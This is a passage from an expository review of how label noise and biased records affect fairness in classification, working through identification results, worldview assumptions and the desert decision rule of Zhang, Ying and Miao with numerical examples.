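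Blanchard and colleagues prove that exactly one irreducible solution fits any two distinct recorded classes, so the data can never refute the assumption of irreducibility. That solution also has the highest total contamination of all those that fit, so the assumption biases the designer toward finding errors. In the world without errors, a designer who assumed irreducibility would conclude that 200 labels in B were wrong when every label was correct.

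This can happen with ordinary data. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two bell curves with the same spread and different averages are mutually irreducible, but two with different spreads are not. Suppose that test scores are spread 1.5 times as widely among ideal positives as among ideal negatives, and that the averages differ by one standard deviation of the negatives' scores. Even if every label is correct, the irreducible solution counts 45% of the recorded positives as wrong. If the averages differ by three standard deviations, the figure falls to 2%.

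A good argument still supports the condition. Blanchard and colleagues show that only the irreducible solution meets four requirements: the rule must work for any two distinct recorded classes, treat positives and negatives alike, respond smoothly to small changes in contamination, and give back the same source distributions after a little contamination is added to them. A designer who wants a different answer has to assume something more specific about the data, such as bell-curve distributions.

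### Evidence from outside the records

A known base rate is sometimes enough to determine the error rates. If an outside survey shows that half of B should be positive, the recorded share of 30% implies that ε⁺ − ε⁻ = 0.4. In this example, some people have no chance of a positive record, which rules out undeserved positives, so ε⁻ = 0 and ε⁺ = 0.4. But if the features only divide each group into two halves, the lowest chance of a positive record in B is 12%. The base rate is then consistent with both ε⁺ = 0.4 with ε⁻ = 0 and ε⁺ = 0.52 with ε⁻ = 0.12.

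A sample of correct labels gives more direct evidence. In the world with errors, the chance that ten randomly chosen recorded negatives are all ideal negatives is about 3%, so a very small sample can tell the two extreme worlds apart. Estimating ε⁺ with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 ideal positives, or 200 randomly chosen members of B.

Several independent labels for each person can also reveal the flip rates, even if every label is unreliable. Suppose three assessors judge each member of B, with the same flip rates and with errors that are independent given the ideal label:

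| Possible world | Positive from one given assessor | Positive from two given assessors | Positive from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ideal positives, ε⁺ = 0.40, ε⁻ = 0 | 30% | 18% | 10.8% |
| 40% ideal positives, ε⁺ = 0.33, ε⁻ = 0.06 | 30% | 18% | 11.9% |
| 30% ideal positives, no errors | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% ideal positives, all three make the same errors | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Two labels rule out the world without errors, but a third is needed to distinguish the first two rows. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a general proof that three independent labels identify the transition matrix and two do not. The proof rests on a theorem by Kruskal about hidden variables with several observed effects. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the same theorem to items labeled for several categories. Labels for two other categories can then serve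 as the second and third observations if they are independent of each other given the hidden label.

The last row of the table shows how much identification depends on the labelers making their errors independently. Three recruiters who share a prejudice will tend to make the same errors, and their agreement will be indistinguishable from accuracy. The same problem arises when three doctors use the same troponin threshold and so miss the same women.

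### When errors depend on a person's features

Under instance-dependent noise, each combination of features has its own two flip rates. For each combination, there are three unknowns, the two flip rates and the chance of an ideal positive, but the records provide only the chance of a positive record. If that chance is 30%, the chance of an ideal positive could be 90%, with two thirds of the ideal positives mislabelled, or 10%, with two ninths of the ideal negatives mislabelled. This is why Choi and colleagues need the records to be independent of the features, given the ideal label and the group.

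Anchor points no longer help much, because each one gives the flip rate only for people like that one. Take the earlier case in which B's 200 wrong labels all belong to graduates of one college, whom employers always reject. The strongest applicants from other colleges have a 100% chance of a positive record. A designer who reads the flip rate from that peak probability will conclude that ε⁺ = 0, although 40% of B's ideal positives have a negative label. Irreducibility also fails as a guide, because the people wrongly recorded as negative are no longer a random sample of the ideal positives, so the recorded classes aren't simple mixtures of P₀ and P₁.

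The base rate and a clean sample would still show that 200 positives are missing. But the base rate can't identify them, and the sample can only if it includes enough graduates of that college. Three independent labels per person can in principle identify flip rates that vary with features, but not here, because employers who always reject these graduates add no information about them. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi list clean samples and anchor points as ways to estimate the transition matrix only for noise that does not vary with features.

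### Two views of the differences between groups

The records are consistent with many possible worlds, so most methods choose among them by assuming something about the groups. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) made these assumptions explicit. It distinguishes the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which holds the measurements. For example, a college might care about grit but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so everyone has to assume something about it.

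Under one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect the construct accurately, apart from small errors. Under the other, "we're all equal", the groups look essentially the same in the construct space, so any large difference between them in the data comes from how the data were produced. Friedler and colleagues note that real differences and biased measurement can occur together, a case neither worldview covers. They add that people who suspect bias often assume equality because they know nothing else about the construct.

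They also allow a second reading of equality. On this reading, the groups may really differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools, but the decision should treat them as if they did not. The mathematics is the same on both readings, which makes it easy to miss that evidence of a real gap would refute the first, a factual claim, but not the second, a moral one.

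The same records can be accurate for one construct and biased for another. Exam results may be a good measure if a college wants to admit students by what they have achieved so far, but a biased one if it wants to admit them by their potential at birth, because the results also reflect their schooling.

The methods described so far need different assumptions:

| Method | Ideal positives in the two groups | Records |
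|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds on the records | May differ in number | Accurate |
| Demographic parity constraint | Equally common | May be biased |
| Equal opportunity in Blum and Stangl's model | Equally common | Only missed positives in B |
| Corrected loss | May differ in number | Flip rates known or estimated |
| Filtering by a classifier's predictions | May differ in number | Errors scattered among correct labels |
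| Flipping labels until the groups match | Equally common | Biased |
| Hidden label that is independent of the group | Equally common | Biased |

A fair representation that contains no information about the group belongs with the last row. Collecting new measurements doesn't require assuming either worldview, but someone still has to decide what to measure.

The choice of worldview matters more than the choice between individual and group measures of fairness. Individual measures require similar decisions for similar people, while group measures compare groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that both families include versions suited to either worldview. Leaving the records alone is not neutral either. Friedler and colleagues say in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2021) that accepting training data as given implies that reproducing them would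 be just.

### What each assumption costs when it is wrong

Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a perfect test exists. A demographic parity constraint would require equal rates of diagnosis, say 15% in each group. A quarter of the patients in A would then go undiagnosed, and five in every hundred people in B would be diagnosed with a disease they don't have. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove that in general, accuracy under demographic parity, averaged over the two groups, is at most one minus half the true difference between their rates. In this example, that limit is 95%.

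Equality can also conflict with the law. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer discriminated unlawfully when it discarded the results of a genuine job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

Trusting the records can be just as harmful. A model trained on the old troponin diagnoses in Edinburgh would learn to miss the kind of women whom doctors had missed, and it could easily pass an equalised-odds check against those diagnoses. Yeom and Tschantz define disparity amplification as a gap in a model's predictions that is larger than the gap in the ideal labels. They prove that equalised odds rules this out if the records are accurate, but not if they are biased.

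The two worlds of the running example show both costs. A designer who assumes that the groups are equal gives a positive prediction to everyone in B with at least a 30% chance of a positive record, while one who trusts the records requires 50%. The table gives accuracy in B, measured against the ideal labels:

| True world | Designer assumes equality | Designer trusts the records |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 75% | 64% |
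| Without errors | 65% | 72% |

Trusting the records when they contain errors means rejecting 347 of the 500 ideal positives instead of 125. Assuming equality when the records are correct means accepting 275 ideal negatives instead of 75. How much harm these wrong acceptances do depends on the decision. An undeserved interview does an applicant little harm, but a borrower who defaults on an undeserved loan is worse off than before.

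Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is ever exactly true. They propose a compromise in which real differences account for a share φ of the recorded gap, and a model passes if the gap in its predictions is at most φ times the recorded one. φ is 0 if the groups are equal and 1 if the records are accurate. With a recorded gap of 20 points and φ = 0.5, the predictions may differ by up to 10 points. This makes the assumption easy to state and vary, but the designer still needs a basis for choosing φ. The test also considers only the size of the gap. In one of their examples, a model gives half of each group a positive prediction, so it has no gap and passes, but it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

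### Ideal distributions that always exist

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) look for an ideal world in which a fair classifier is also the most accurate one. They treat the recorded labels as true and place the bias in the features. These are measured with more noise for the unprivileged group, which makes its positives and negatives harder to tell apart. For simplicity, they assume that half of each group are positives.

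Their main theorem states that if a classifier satisfies equal opportunity but loses accuracy on the biased data, there always exist ideal distributions on which it loses none. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, negatives average 0 and positives 4, so the best cut-off is 2 and misses 2.3% of the positives. In group B, negatives average 1 and positives 4, so the best cut-off is 2.5 and misses 6.7%. Lowering B's cut-off to 2 equalises the two miss rates but raises B's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If B's negatives also averaged 0, the best cut-off for B would be 2 as well, and there would be no trade-off.

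Dutta and colleagues suggest that such distributions may be what an unbiased measurement would have produced, or may describe the construct space itself. The theorem supports the view that accuracy on biased data is a poor target, as Wick and colleagues had argued from simulations. But it isn't evidence that the ideal distributions describe the real world. In the same example, an unfair cut-off of 3 for B, which misses 16% of its positives, would be the most accurate if B's negatives averaged 2. Unless something else limits which distributions count as ideal, nearly any rule can be the most accurate for some distribution.

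Their more practical result is that collecting more features can shrink the trade-off on real data if those features better separate B's positives from its negatives. This result requires no claim about an ideal world.

### Deserved decisions

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, address both the statistical and the normative question. Drawing on philosophical work on desert, they define the ideal label as the "desert decision", the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Their main assumption is that people with the same relevant features deserve a positive decision equally often, whatever their group.

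This differs from both worldviews. The records may be biased, and ideal positives may also be more common in one group if its members' features differ. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B are in the upper half, and 80% of people in the upper half deserve a positive decision, compared with 20% in the lower half. The deserved rates are then 56% for A and 44% for B. Zhang, Ying and Miao would treat this 12-point gap as legitimate, while someone who assumes equality would treat it as bias. If past discrimination explains why fewer members of B are in the upper half, the disagreement is about which disadvantages a decision should make up for, and no data set can resolve it.

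Equal treatment of equal features isn't enough to identify the ideal label, since labels assigned by coin toss satisfy it too. Zhang, Ying and Miao add two assumptions. The first is that nobody in B gets an undeserved positive and nobody in A is wrongly denied one, so ε⁻(B) = ε⁺(A) = 0. The second is that there is an auxiliary variable w, with values 0 and 1, that helps predict what people deserve but does not affect the errors.

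They explain the result by counting. For people who are alike in all other features, there are four combinations of group and w. Without assumptions, these involve four unknown chances of deserving a positive and eight unknown flip rates, but the records provide only four numbers. The assumptions reduce the twelve unknowns to four. With m as the share of recorded positives and τ as the chance of deserving one, the equations are

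m(B, w) = τ(w)[1 − ε⁺(B)]
m(A, w) = τ(w) + [1 − τ(w)]ε⁻(A),

and the solution for τ is

τ(w) = m(B, w)[m(A, 1) − m(A, 0)] / {m(B, 1)[1 − m(A, 0)] − m(B, 0)[1 − m(A, 1)]}.

In the two-half version of the running example, let w indicate which half a person is in. The recorded shares in the two halves are 80% and 20% in A, and 48% and 12% in B. The formula gives τ(1) = 0.48 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 0.8 and τ(0) = 0.2, so ε⁺(B) = 0.4. These values are all correct for the world with errors. The method therefore gives a single answer, whereas the model of Choi and colleagues allowed several.

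However, the formula's answer depends heavily on a moral assumption, that people with the same features are equally likely to deserve a positive in either group. If the recorded differences were real, so that people in B's upper half deserved a positive only 48% of the time, the records would be the same and the formula would still return 80%. Zhang, Ying and Miao provide a version that lets the analyst enter a difference between the groups instead. If the analyst enters 32 percentage points for the upper half and 8 for the lower, the formula returns 48% and 12%, which implies that the records contain no errors. The paper presents this option partly as a way to include legitimate support for a disadvantaged group and partly as a sensitivity analysis.

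The assumptions have some testable consequences. For example, A's recorded share must be at least as high as B's for each value of w. Passing such tests doesn't prove the assumptions, but small violations of them may not change the estimates much. If 5% of the undeserving members of B had a positive label in this example, the estimates would rise from 80% to 82% and from 20% to 27%.

In simulations that met the assumptions, with 4,000 people, the method predicted the deserved decision with an AUC of 0.82. Jiang and Nachum's weights reached 0.80, and an ordinary model that ignored the group reached 0.77.

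Zhang, Ying and Miao also applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, using résumé quality as w. They estimate that 1.6% of employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones. The errors were mostly missed callbacks for applicants with Black-sounding names. In one cluster of 100 to 200 applicants for sales jobs, the estimated flip rate was about 60%.

The 1.6% figure hardly depends on the auxiliary variable. Callback rates were 9.65% for White-sounding names and 6.45% for Black-sounding ones, and each kind of name appeared on half the résumés. If errors can only favour applicants with White-sounding names or harm those with Black-sounding names, and the two groups are equally deserving, the overall error rate must be half the 3.2-point gap. The auxiliary variable is needed to locate the errors and to divide the total between undeserved and missed callbacks.

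Zhang, Ying and Miao expect some readers to find the desert decision "metaphysical or unverifiable", and reply that it can still lead to useful methods. But the assumptions limit what "deserved" can mean in this application. If employers never overlook a deserving applicant with a White-sounding name, at most 9.65% of applicants can deserve a callback. A qualified applicant whom employers would have ignored under either name then counts as undeserving.
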